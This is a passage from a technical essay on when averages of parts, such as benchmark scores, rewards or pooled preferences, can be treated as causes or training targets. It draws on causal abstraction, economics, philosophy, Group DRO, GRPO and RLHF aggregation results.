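The opposite can also happen, with the average hiding confounding that exists for each product. Suppose two products sell for 10 and 2 euros at full price and for 5 and 1 euros at a discount, and customers who buy a discounted item always buy the same item at full price too. The number of discounted purchases then affects both full-price sales and revenue, so it is a real confounder for each product. In the records, an extra full-price sale goes with 15 euros of revenue for one product and 3 for the other, or 9 on average. An action that raises only full-price sales brings in 10 or 2 euros per item, but the average is still 9 if seven eighths of the extra sales are of the expensive product. With suitable random variation in the mix, the whole distribution of revenue matches the records, and the confounding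 seems to have vanished. This works only if the full prices are different enough. If both products cost 10 euros at full price, every extra full-price sale brings in exactly 10, while the records show an average of 13.

If an experiment that changes an average agrees with past data, the agreement is evidence about that way of changing the average, but only weak evidence about other ways.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that past data on the averages can correctly predict how setting the average will affect the outcome, even if nobody knows the causal model of the parts. This holds if nothing confounds the parts and the outcome, and if whoever sets the average does so in a way that gives the parts the same distribution they had in past cases with that average. They call this a natural macro-intervention, and Shop A's owner performed one.

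The result depends on the population. If the variance in sales of the expensive product were three times as large, a natural intervention would bring in 8 euros per extra item instead of 6. Tsao and colleagues have further objections to interventions that copy the observed distribution. Waiting until the parts happen to produce the desired total is sampling, and if a confounder is present, it can suggest an effect where none exists. Zhu and colleagues avoid that problem by assuming an unconfounded relation and setting the parts afresh, but they still face the objection that past cases exist only for values that have already occurred. This seems serious for model training, because developers usually want a higher average than any earlier model reached, and no records show how the parts would be distributed at that average.

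### When the direction of causation depends on the available actions

Even the direction of causation between two averages is not always fixed. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) points out that it is unclear which policies intervene on a quantity such as gross national product and which intervene on something else that also changes it. An intervention on X is usually defined as an action that affects other variables only through X, but we can't check this without already knowing the causal structure. The paper therefore first chooses a set of elementary actions, then defines the causal structure so that each action changes the mechanism of only one variable.

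Four variables are enough to see what this implies for averages. A school has two equally sized classes, with study hours X₁ and X₂ and marks Y₁ and Y₂. In class 1, each hour of study raises marks by 2 points. In class 2, good marks encourage pupils to study, and each point adds half an hour:

Y₁ = 2·X₁ + other influences

X₂ = 0.5·Y₂ + other influences

The school looks only at average hours, X̄ = (X₁ + X₂)/2, and average marks, Ȳ = (Y₁ + Y₂)/2. The head teacher can set an extra hour of homework or mark 2 points more generously.

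| Action | Change in average hours | Change in average marks |
|---|---|---|
| More homework in class 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Generous marking in class 1 | 0 | +1 |
| More homework in class 2 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Generous marking in class 2 | +0.5 | +1 |

The causal direction between average homework hours and average marks depends on which class the head teacher can act on. In class 1, changing hours changes marks, but changing marks doesn't change hours. If the head teacher can act only on that class, average hours cause average marks. In class 2 the effect runs the other way, so if the head teacher can act only on class 2, average marks cause average hours. The equations and the past data are the same in both cases. If the head teacher can act on both classes, neither direction holds for the averages, because adding homework in class 1 raises average marks and adding it in class 2 doesn't change them.

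Janzing and Garrido Mejia's approach allows causal claims about averages but requires people to state which actions they have in mind. One could instead hold that the real causal relations exist only within the classes, not between the averages. This is consistent, but it would also rule out most causal claims in economics.

The effect of changing an amount can also depend on the action used to change it. The hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else add up to 24, so a person can exercise more only by spending less time on something else. The health effect of an extra hour of exercise depends on whether it replaces work or sleep. Similarly, the shares of a training data set add up to one, so the effect of increasing the share of code depends on what the code replaces.

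### Composite goods and equal slopes

Economists had to treat "food" or "the consumer" as a single thing long before computer scientists studied causal abstraction, and they found two conditions that justify doing so.

The composite commodity theorem, which John Hicks set out in *Value and Capital* (1939), restricts the environment. If the prices of a group of goods always change in the same proportion, the group behaves like one good. Let beef and beans have base prices p₁ and p₂, and let their actual prices be t·p₁ and t·p₂, where t is the common factor by which prices have changed. A household with income m buys x₁ of beef, x₂ of beans and z of everything else at price q. Its budget is

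t·(p₁x₁ + p₂x₂) + q·z = m

The amount of food, valued at base prices, is F = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂. For each value of F, the household picks the best combination of beef and beans it can get for F. That choice doesn't depend on t if z is held constant, so we can describe the household's preferences in terms of F and z alone. The household then faces an ordinary choice between two goods with the budget t·F + q·z = m. The theorem places no restriction on tastes, and the household may eat more beans and less beef when t rises. But if beef doubles in price while beans get cheaper, F no longer behaves like a single good.

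The theorem works because the prices have only one way to move. Averages of scores can benefit from something similar. In the working model of levels and loadings, if the common factor θ is the only thing that changes, the parts always move in the same proportions, and the average has a definite effect even if the loadings are unequal. (This assumes that θ is something a developer can change, and it remains open whether a general factor of model ability is a cause at all.)

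Zhu and colleagues give a simple example of fixed proportions. Suppose one of the shops sells 300 of the expensive product and 100 of the cheap one, then expands into a country where customers buy in the same pattern. Sales of both products grow by the same percentage, and the extra items bring in an average of 8 euros each. The effect of "one more sale" is 6 euros if the owner keeps the usual day-to-day mix, 2 euros if the owner advertises the cheap product, and 8 euros if the owner enters a similar market.

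William Gorman's condition, from *Community Preference Fields* (1953), restricts the parts instead. Gorman asked when a population's total demand depends only on its total income and not on who has the money. At given prices, let household i spend

c_i = a_i + b_i·m_i

on food, where m_i is its income. Moving one euro from household 1 to household 2 leaves total income unchanged but changes total spending on food by b₂ − b₁. Total income can determine total spending for every distribution only if all the slopes are equal. If they are, the sum is Σ a_i + b·Σ m_i. The constants a_i may differ as much as they like, so a household that spends 900 euros on food and one that spends 200 can both belong to the same aggregate.

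Gorman's condition is the equal-effects case of the formula for aggregates, and it makes the distribution of income irrelevant. Hicks's condition restricts how prices can move but not what tastes people have. Equal slopes are hard to find in practice, because poorer households usually spend more of an extra euro on food than richer ones. For benchmark averages, the fixed proportions that Hicks requires may be more realistic. A developer can at least check whether earlier changes of the same kind, such as larger models trained on the same data, moved subtask scores in stable proportions.

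### Aggregated treatments in empirical studies

Researchers often regress an outcome on a total, such as years of schooling or hours of activities, and interpret the coefficient as the effect of one more unit. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) shows that this interpretation can be wrong even if each person's activities are assigned at random.

In the running example used by Caetano and colleagues, children do some combination of homework, music lessons and sports, and the researcher records only the number of activities. The apparent effect of a second activity is the difference between the mean outcomes of children with two activities and children with one. Some of the comparisons behind this difference are what Caetano and colleagues call congruent, meaning that they add an activity and keep the existing one, as when children who do homework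 and music are compared with children who do only homework. Others are incongruent, meaning that they add two activities and remove one, as when children who do homework and music are compared with children who do only sports.

The difference in means is a weighted average of such comparisons, but the weights aren't unique. If all combinations with the same number of activities are equally common, one valid set of weights uses only the six congruent comparisons and another uses only the three incongruent ones. Both give the same difference in means, so we can't tell from the data which interpretation is right.

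Sometimes no congruent interpretation exists. Caetano and colleagues consider a case where 80% of the children with one activity do homework, and 80% of those with two do music and sports. At least 60% of the weight must go to comparing children who do music and sports with children who do only homework. If homework raises a skill score by 10 points, and music and sports raise it by 1 point each, children with one activity average 8.2 points and children with two average 3.8. A second activity seems to lower the score by 4.4 points, even though every activity raises it.

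An incongruent comparison amounts to a chain of congruent ones, some of which count negatively. The difference between doing homework and music and doing sports alone equals

- the effect of adding music to homework,
- plus the effect of adding homework to sports,
- minus the effect of adding sports to homework.

The more sports help a child who already does homework, the worse this comparison looks. These negative weights allow the total to have the wrong sign.

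The share of incongruent comparisons grows quickly with the number of parts. With three yes-or-no activities, 3 of the 15 possible comparisons between neighbouring totals are incongruent, and with five activities, 130 of 210 are. The weight these comparisons get depends on the data. In an application to children's enrichment activities and noncognitive skills, they got at least 30 to 40% of the weight for some of the effects. Estimates that left them out were about twice as large.

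Caetano and colleagues offer two checks for researchers who have data on the parts. Incongruent comparisons are unavoidable if the mean of any part falls as the total rises. The total is too coarse if people with the same total but different combinations of parts have different average outcomes, assuming nothing else differs between them. Both checks also apply to a table of subtask scores, where one can look for subtasks that get worse as the average improves.

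Tsao and colleagues studied what happens when randomisation is impossible and researchers use an instrument, meaning something that shifts the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. Angrist and Krueger (1991), for example, used people's quarter of birth to estimate the effect of schooling on wages, because school-leaving rules gave some birthdays slightly more schooling. If the instrument changes part j by δ_j, the standard estimate converges to

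Σ β_j·δ_j / Σ α_j·δ_j

This is the effect of an action that changes the parts in the same proportions as the instrument does. Quarter of birth mostly adds a little time at the end of school, so the estimate applies to policies that do the same. It may not apply to an extra year of kindergarten.

In one of their simulations, two equally weighted parts have effects of 1 and 2 and respond equally to the instrument, so the estimate converges to 1.5. The true effect of raising the total by one unit ranges from 0 to 4, depending on how a policy changes the parts. In another simulation, the policy raises one part by 2 and lowers the other by 1. At one of the settings, the estimate converges to 0.5 while the true effect is −4. Larger samples don't correct this error, because the instrument changes the parts differently than the policy does.

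The extreme values in these simulations come from policies that lower one of the parts. If both parts rise or stay the same, the true effect in the first simulation lies between 1 and 2. This suggests that if every part helps the outcome and no part falls, raising the total can't hurt, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. That weaker guarantee may often be enough. Tsao and colleagues set a stricter standard because they want the estimate to support policy advice. They find that it matches the policy's effect only under special conditions. The clearest are that the effects are proportional to the weights or that the policy happens to imitate the instrument. Someone who sees only the total can't verify either condition.

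### Does an average that predicts also explain?

An average can predict an outcome reliably without explaining it. In a toy example from Eberhardt, horizontal and vertical bars in an image both predict a person's behaviour, but only the horizontal bar causes it. A hidden common cause links the vertical bar to the behaviour.

James Woodward's condition for when a coarse variable can explain an outcome applies directly to averages. The detailed variables must affect the outcome, but changing them must make no difference when the coarse variable's value does not change. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance in *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018). He allows exceptions, so the condition can hold for nearly all changes within some range.

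The temperature of a gas is an average that meets this condition, since it is proportional to the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. The molecules' speeds differ enormously, but the pressure on the container doesn't depend on which molecules are fast, or on whether a flame or a piston heated the gas. Collisions redistribute the energy within a tiny fraction of a second, so every method of reaching a temperature soon leads to the same distribution of speeds. Zhu and colleagues likewise cite equilibrium thermodynamics as a case where natural interventions do exist. Nothing comparable redistributes a language model's skills. If a model gains ten points in chess, the gain doesn't spread to its other skills, so the usefulness of temperature is no reason to trust a benchmark average.

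Biologists and philosophers have argued about a harder case, in which the average predicts perfectly. *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (Sober and Lewontin, 1982) discusses genes whose effect depends on the partner gene. In the familiar example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, and two copies cause a severe disease. Suppose the relative chances of survival are 0.9 with no copy, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two. A gene's averaged fitness is its mean relative chance of survival over the partners it meets. If 1% of these genes in the population are the sickle-cell type, 99% of sickle-cell genes have a normal partner, and their averaged fitness is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.992. The normal gene's averaged fitness is 0.901, so the sickle-cell gene spreads.

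With random mating, these averages correctly predict the gene's frequency in the next generation, but Sober and Lewontin deny that the averages describe a cause. They argue that the gene has no single effect on survival, because it helps in one context and harms in another, so the average is an artefact of the calculation. Their argument is strongest when the gene's frequency reaches one ninth. Both genes then have an averaged fitness of 0.911 and the frequency stops changing. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that selection had ended, although people with two copies are still dying at a high rate.

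Sterelny and Kitcher (1988) replied in *The Return of the Gene* that a gene's partner is part of its environment, so the sickle-cell gene has a definite effect relative to a given partner. They also argued that Sober and Lewontin's standard would rule out too much, because the fitness of a whole organism is also an average over environments. Dark moths may survive better overall in a polluted wood even if a few clean trees favour pale ones, and most biologists would still say that dark wings help there.

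The reply refutes the claim that averaging over contexts always disqualifies a cause. It is weaker for the sickle-cell gene itself, because selection changes the mix of contexts. Each generation of selection changes how often the gene is paired with another copy of itself, whereas a wood can keep roughly the same proportion of clean trees for years. At a frequency of 30%, the sickle-cell gene's average fitness is 0.76, against 0.93 for the normal gene, so the gene that spread when it was rare now declines. Predicting beyond the next generation therefore requires going back to the three survival rates and calculating new averages.

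## Optimisation theory: what maximising a mean does to its parts

Training on an average changes the parts that the average summarises. Let J_g be the mean reward of subgroup g, and let φ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The overall mean reward is

J(φ) = Σ w_g·J_g(φ)

A training algorithm moves the parameters in small steps along the gradient ∇J, the direction in which J rises fastest. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

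∇J = Σ w_g·∇J_g

Each subgroup pulls on the parameters in proportion to its share and to how steeply its own reward responds. Its level doesn't appear.

### The exchange rate between subgroups

The weights determine how large a loss in one subgroup training will accept for a gain in another. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, a change that raises the majority's score by 1 point and lowers the minority's by 15 raises the mean by 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 15 = 0.20. A 1-point gain for the majority raises the mean as long as the minority loses less than 19 points, whether the minority started at 90 or at 20.

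Levels still matter indirectly, because they determine the slopes. On the earlier S-shaped curve, the slope at a success rate p is p(1−p), which is 0.09 at 90%, 0.24 at 60% and 0.16 at 20%. The same improvement on the underlying scale therefore adds 2.7 times as much to the mean at 60% as at 90%, and 1.5 times as much as at 20%. A developer who has limited compute and wants the highest mean will start with the subtask at 60% and stop when the marginal gains are equal across subtasks, which can leave their success rates far apart.

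Whether a step harms a subgroup depends on the directions of the gradients. A small step of size η along ∇J changes subgroup g's reward by about

η · Σ_h w_h·(∇J_g · ∇J_h)

The dot product ∇J_g · ∇J_h is positive when the parameter changes that help subgroup h also help subgroup g, and negative when they hurt it. If no pair of subgroups has a negative dot product, a small enough gradient step on the mean can't lower any subgroup's score. A common factor in the subgroup scores of finished models doesn't guarantee that no pair has a negative dot product.

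Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient of the reward is (1, 0) for the majority and (−0.6, 0.8) for the minority. These gradients conflict because their dot product is negative (−0.6). Weights of 0.95 and 0.05 give a combined gradient of (0.92, 0.04), and a step along it changes the majority's reward by +0.92 and the minority's by −0.52 per unit of step size η. Equal weights give (0.2, 0.4), which raises both rewards by 0.2. Training on the 0.95/0.05 mean still follows the first direction, because it raises that mean more than twice as fast for a step of the same length.

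### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

Changing the weights doesn't always correct an imbalance between subgroups. Suppose a developer can choose among three models that score 90 and 20, 20 and 90, or 50 and 50 on two subgroups. All three are efficient, meaning that switching to another model improves one subgroup's score only by lowering the other's. With weight w on the first subgroup and 1 − w on the second, the lopsided models average 20 + 70w and 90 − 70w, and at least one of these is always 55 or more. The balanced model averages 50 whatever the weights are, so maximising a weighted mean never selects it.

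Maximising a weighted sum can reach only the part of the frontier that bulges outwards, but randomising between models can fill in the part that curves inwards. If the developer tosses a coin to decide which of the two lopsided models answers each request, both subgroups score 55 in expectation, although any single request may still go to a model that handles it badly.

The same problem arises when training adjusts parameters continuously. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example with two data points and one parameter. One setting of the parameter keeps the worse of the two losses to 0.6, but minimising a weighted average of the losses leads to a worse loss of 1.0, whatever the weights. The paper also proves that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). Neural networks don't have convex losses,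 and even in the convex case, finding the weights requires solving the worst-case problem first.

### Worst-group and intermediate objectives

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, targets the worst subgroup directly. With L_g for the average loss on subgroup g, it minimises the largest L_g. An equivalent form is a game in which one player chooses the parameters and an opponent chooses weights q_g that add up to one:

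minimise over φ the maximum over q of Σ q_g·L_g(φ)

The opponent's best reply puts all the weight on the subgroup with the highest loss. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues approaches this gradually, repeating three steps:

1. Draw a subgroup at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply that subgroup's weight by exp(η_q·ℓ), where η_q is a step size, and rescale all weights to add up to one.
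3. Adjust the parameters to lower ℓ, by an amount proportional to the subgroup's new weight.

Suppose three subgroups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. If η_q = 0.5, the weights are 3%, 12% and 86% after ten draws from each subgroup. In real training, the heavily weighted loss would fall and weight would then shift to the other subgroups. An earlier algorithm put all the weight on the subgroup with the highest loss at each iteration, but Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable. They prove that, for convex losses, their version's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps.

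Under this objective, the level constants a_g, which cancel when we track changes in a mean, determine which subgroup training focuses on. That is reasonable if a subgroup's level of 20 means that the model serves its users badly. If it means that the subgroup's items are mislabelled or impossible, training may focus mostly on a loss that can't fall. Group DRO also protects only subgroups defined in advance.

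The two objectives can coincide. Since losses aren't negative, the mean loss is at least w_g·L_g, and so

L_g ≤ (mean loss) / w_g

If the mean loss is 0.001, a subgroup with a 1% share has a loss of at most 0.1, and if the mean loss is zero, so is every subgroup's. Large networks can often fit their training data perfectly, and Sagawa and colleagues point out that a model that is optimal for the mean is then also optimal for the worst group. The bound applies only to training loss, so a small subgroup can still do much worse on new data. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues try adding C/√n_g to each subgroup's loss, where n_g is its number of examples and C is a constant. The section on training experiments gives their results.

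Between the mean and the worst group lie objectives that give extra weight to bad cases. Conditional value at risk averages the worst share α of cases. For equal subtasks at 90, 60 and 20, it is 56.7 with α = 1, 33.3 with α = ½ and 20 with α = ⅓. A smoother option is

(1/t) · log Σ w_g·exp(t·L_g)

which approaches the mean as t goes to zero and the worst loss as t grows. Each subgroup's gradient then gets a weight proportional to w_g·exp(t·L_g). For losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 and equal shares, the weights are 23%, 31% and 46% at t = 1, and at t = 5 they match the lopsided ones in the Group DRO example.

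One can also transform the scores before averaging and maximise Σ w_g·h(s_g), where h is an increasing function. Each subgroup's gradient then has weight w_g·h′(s_g). If h is the logarithm, a small gain counts 4.5 times as much at a score of 20 as at 90.

### The case for the mean and the case for the worst-off

Philosophers and economists have argued over the same choice for societies. John Harsanyi defended the mean with two arguments. In a 1953 article, he imagined someone choosing between societies who would have an equal chance of being any member of the chosen one. A rational chooser would maximise expected utility, which here equals the members' average utility. In 1955 he added a theorem. Suppose that individuals' preferences and society's preferences all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Then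 social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Harsanyi's sum of utilities still takes poverty into account, because an extra euro usually adds more utility for a poor person than for a rich one. In his view, giving the badly off additional weight would count the same consideration twice.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a weighted sum cannot account for the fairness of a procedure. If two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to one of them, but with equal weights both options have the same expected total.

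John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they will be, but he denied that they could treat every position as equally likely. He argued that they have no basis for probabilities, care little about gains above a secure minimum, and face some alternatives with outcomes nobody could accept, so they would choose the arrangement in which the worst-off position is as good as possible. He also thought that utilitarians wrongly extend to society a principle that suits a single person. Someone can accept pain today for a larger benefit tomorrow because the same person receives both, but one person's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss.

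Harsanyi replied that maximising the minimum is absurd as a general rule for decisions. A person following it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago and keep a dull one in New York, because the flight to Chicago might crash. This objection is weaker against Rawls, who proposed the rule for a society's basic institutions and measured people's positions by goods such as income and opportunity.

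In model training, whether the mean is a good objective depends largely on whether the subgroups are different people. If one user needs help with both arithmetic and French, a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other, and the mean seems the natural objective. If the subgroups are different users, Rawls's complaint applies to the trade of 15 points against 1. Harsanyi's theorem gives limited support for that trade, since it concerns utilities rather than percentages of correct answers and doesn't determine the weights.

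### What group-normalised training averages

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train language models on problems with checkable answers. For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers, and each answer i gets a reward R_i. The algorithm then computes the "advantage"

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The division looks like a technical detail, but it changes which average the training maximises. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out the new one for rewards of 0 and 1.

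Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a certain prompt, and let p be the total probability of the correct answers. For any answer, ∇π(y) = π(y)·∇log π(y). Summing over the correct answers, which have R = 1, gives

∇p = E[R·∇log π(y)]

where E is the average over sampled answers. A simple algorithm from 1992 called REINFORCE takes steps along this estimate, so it maximises the plain mean of p over prompts. Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't change the direction on average, because E[∇log π(y)] is zero. A reward of 0 or 1 has standard deviation √(p(1−p)), so for large groups the expected GRPO update for one prompt is

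∇p / √(p(1−p))

This is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), whose derivative with respect to p is 1/√(p(1−p)). GRPO therefore maximises the mean of 2·arcsin(√p) over prompts. Replacing the division with a different operation changes the function h in the same way:

| Method | h(p) | Weight at p = 0.5 | at 0.1 | at 0.01 | at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2·arcsin(√p) | 2 | 3.3 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
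| Sampling until enough answers are correct, then imitating those | log p | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1.01 |
| GRPO with the variance in place of the standard deviation | about log(p/(1−p)) | 4 | 11.1 | 101 | 101 |

Under GRPO, a one-point gain on a prompt with a 1% success rate counts as much as a five-point gain on a prompt at 50%. The weight is just as high at 99% as at 1%, so GRPO does not favour weak prompts in general. It rewards evenness among prompts below 50% and unevenness among those above. For example, two prompts at 25% score higher under this objective than one at 1% and one at 49%, but two at 75% score lower than one at 51% and one at 99%.

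The gradient ∇p is small when p is near 0 or 1, which counteracts the extra weight. If a prompt's log-odds of success is a single parameter, ∇p equals p(1−p). The gradient for that parameter is then about 25 times smaller at a 1% success rate than at 50% under the plain mean, and about 5 times smaller under GRPO.

The weights in the table also assume very large groups. Davis and Recht give a formula for finite ones, which for groups of eight answers yields the following:

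| Success rate | Weight, very large groups | Weight, groups of 8 | Groups of 8 without any signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 2.3 | 43% |
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.6 | 92% |

With eight answers per prompt, GRPO gives a prompt with a 1% success rate only 1.4 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate, so in practice it may be much closer to maximising the plain mean than the arcsine formula suggests.

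The last column explains most of the difference. When the answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong, each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The chance of such a group is p⁸ + (1−p)⁸. A prompt that the model solves 1% of the time therefore contributes nothing in about 92 groups out of 100, and a prompt that it never solves contributes nothing in any group. The mean nominally covers all the prompts, but the update at any moment comes mostly from those with middling success rates, and which prompts these are changes as the model improves.

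*BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) proposes a partial remedy that mixes the group's own statistics with a running record for similar prompts. Suppose similar prompts have had a mean reward of 0.2 and a variance of 0.16, and the method weights the record and the current group equally. In a group of eight failures, each answer then gets an advantage of −0.35 instead of zero. The model becomes less likely to repeat those answers, but it still learns nothing about what a right answer looks like. Other developers instead change the sampling so that fewer prompts of this kind enter a batch.

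Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to the plain mean. A sufficiently flexible model would reach p = 1 on every prompt whichever h is used. They compare the choice to the debate over the best loss function for a classifier. But training usually stops well before every prompt is solved, and then improving on some prompts may mean doing worse on others. The weights that h gives to prompts influence which trade-offs training makes, though Davis and Recht concede that the practical effect is hard to guess when there are many questions.

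### When the reward has several components

Developers often add up several rewards for each answer, such as one for a translation's accuracy and one for its readability. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that in GRPO the rewards with the largest variance dominate the sum, even though it looks like an equal-weight average.

Let σ_i be the standard deviation of component i over the sampled answers, σ the standard deviation of the total, and X_i the sum of component i's covariances with the other components. The advantage is the total minus its mean, divided by σ, so it has a standard deviation of 1 and a covariance of (σ_i² + X_i)/σ with component i. Dividing by σ_i gives the correlation:

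Corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ·σ_i)

When components are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with their sum is σ_i/σ, where σ_i is the component's standard deviation and σ is the sum's. If one component has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 5, then σ = √26 and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The component means cancel, so a reward that stays near 0.9 has no more influence than one that stays near 0.2 with the same spread.

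This gets worse when the components conflict. If the same two components have a correlation of −0.4, the smaller one's correlation with the advantage is −0.21. Training then tends to favour answers that score worse on that component, even though the developer included it in the sum to maximise it.

The division by the standard deviation isn't to blame. Ichihara and colleagues derive the same correlations for Dr. GRPO, a variant without it, because dividing the whole sum by one number can't change how the components compare. Their own method standardises each component before adding. With K uncorrelated components, each one then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two. In the example with conflicting components, both correlations become 0.55. (In one translation experiment, plain GRPO drove up the Japanese readability score by producing English.)

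In the plain sum, a point on either component counts equally, but after standardising, a point on the component with the smaller spread counts as much as five on the other. This ratio varies from prompt to prompt because it depends on the spread of the sampled answers' scores. Standardising helps when it reduces the influence of a component whose variance is mostly measurement noise, but it also amplifies a component on which the answers hardly differ. Ichihara and colleagues accept that equal influence can be wrong, for example when one component measures safety and another style, and suggest adding explicit weights after standardising.

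### What pooled preferences add up to

Many tasks have no checkable answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices and train the language model to maximise the predicted reward. It is tempting to read that reward as the average of what people want. The usual fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each answer a a score û(a) and sets the probability that a rater prefers a to b at

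σ(û(a) − û(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

(From here on, σ is this S-shaped function and no longer a standard deviation.) Raters differ in ways the data don't record, such as their income or how they read the instructions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that pooling such raters ranks the answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another answer.

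The core of the proof resembles the Rasch model's estimate of ability. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores satisfy, for every answer a,

Σ_c σ(û(a) − û(c)) = Σ_c P(a beats c)

with both sums over the other answers c. The predicted number of wins must equal the actual number. The left side rises with û(a), so an answer that wins more often gets a higher score, and how strongly people felt about each win never enters.

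Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three answers. 60% of people value answer a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values c at 2. The 10% who value b at 1 are among the 40% who value a at 0.

| Answer | Mean utility | Wins against a | against b | against c | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6.0 | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
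| b | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 65% |
| c | 2.0 | 40% | 10% | – | 25% |

Answer a has the highest mean utility and beats each rival in a majority of comparisons, yet the reward model puts b first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* makes the same point about feedback training in general, namely that such objectives can miss an option that would win every head-to-head vote. If we remove c, which nobody would choose, a comes first again. (Dependence on irrelevant options is a central theme of Arrow's theorem, which belongs with the comparisons of averaging rules.)

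A Borda count effectively averages the position that each person gives an answer in their own ranking, instead of the utility they get from it. In another of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a college-advice chatbot learns to say little about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, because most of its users are well off and slightly prefer other content. Mean utility would be higher if the chatbot gave the information, because the few who need it gain so much. The Borda count also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which can be an advantage.

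The two rankings agree when the differences between raters act like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. In general, though, no method can recover mean utilities from comparisons if people always pick the answer they prefer. Suppose answer a is worth 0 to everybody, and answer b is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the rest. Half of the people pick b, and its mean utility is 1, which is higher than a's. If b is instead worth 1 to half of the people and −3 to the rest, half still pick b, but its mean utility is −1, which is lower than a's.

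### How far the result can fall short of the mean

Real choices are noisy, and the noise carries some information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much. In its model, each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers a to b with probability σ(β·(u(a) − u(b))), where a larger β means more consistent choices. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the worst possible population, with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half of the achievable average utility.

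Pooled comparisons can rank the wrong option first when people choose more consistently (higher β). Suppose 80% of people prefer a by 0.1 and 20% prefer b by 0.9, so that b is better on average by 0.10. With β = 1, a wins only 48% of the pooled comparisons, so the pool correctly ranks b first. With β = 10, a wins 58% and is wrongly ranked first. The curve σ is nearly straight at low β, which keeps win rates roughly proportional to differences in utility, so they average correctly. As β rises, the curve flattens out over these differences, and a strong preference produces much the same win rate as a moderate one.

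If each person supplies one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

on some population. This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. At β = 5, someone choosing between the best and the worst possible answer picks the best 99.3% of the time, so even quite reliable raters leave a lot of room for loss.

RLHF's distortion exceeds this minimum. It is at least about β for large β, even if the trained model can differ from the original without limit. When developers penalise or limit that difference, as they normally do, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the pairs being compared are sampled in a correlated way, no function of β bounds the distortion. Nash learning from human feedback matches the minimum in all these settings. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would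 beat in pairwise comparisons, which avoids fitting a single reward to a divided population.

These are worst cases, and typical populations may lose much less. The results still undermine the assumption that a higher learned reward means higher average utility. Gölz and colleagues regard average utility as a minimal requirement, and a method can meet it while still treating a minority badly.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to subgroups by letting the model give different people different answers. Its algorithm asymptotically achieves the same factor for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap, measured against the best single mix of answers for each group. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size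 of the smallest group. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Personalising can also remove a trade-off that a shared answer creates. Suppose half of the users get a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from another, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Any single mix of the two answers yields an average utility of ½, but a model that can tell the users apart can give everyone 1. But Brodkey and colleagues show that no personalised method can improve on the worst-case factor if the information about users is unrelated to their tastes.

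## Score tables: do models differ along one common factor?

Researchers can partly test whether the parts of an average move together, and there is plenty of data for finished models. They take a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and check whether the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others.

Models nearly always differ along one common factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gathered published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare in pairs, and all 28 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96 with a mean of 0.82. Outside these eight, HumanEval (a programming benchmark) and MMLU-Pro (a set of hard exam questions) correlated at only 0.04. In 1904, Charles Spearman found the same pattern of positive correlations, which psychologists call the positive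 manifold, in people's test results. He explained it by a single "general intelligence", or g.

### From correlations to a first component

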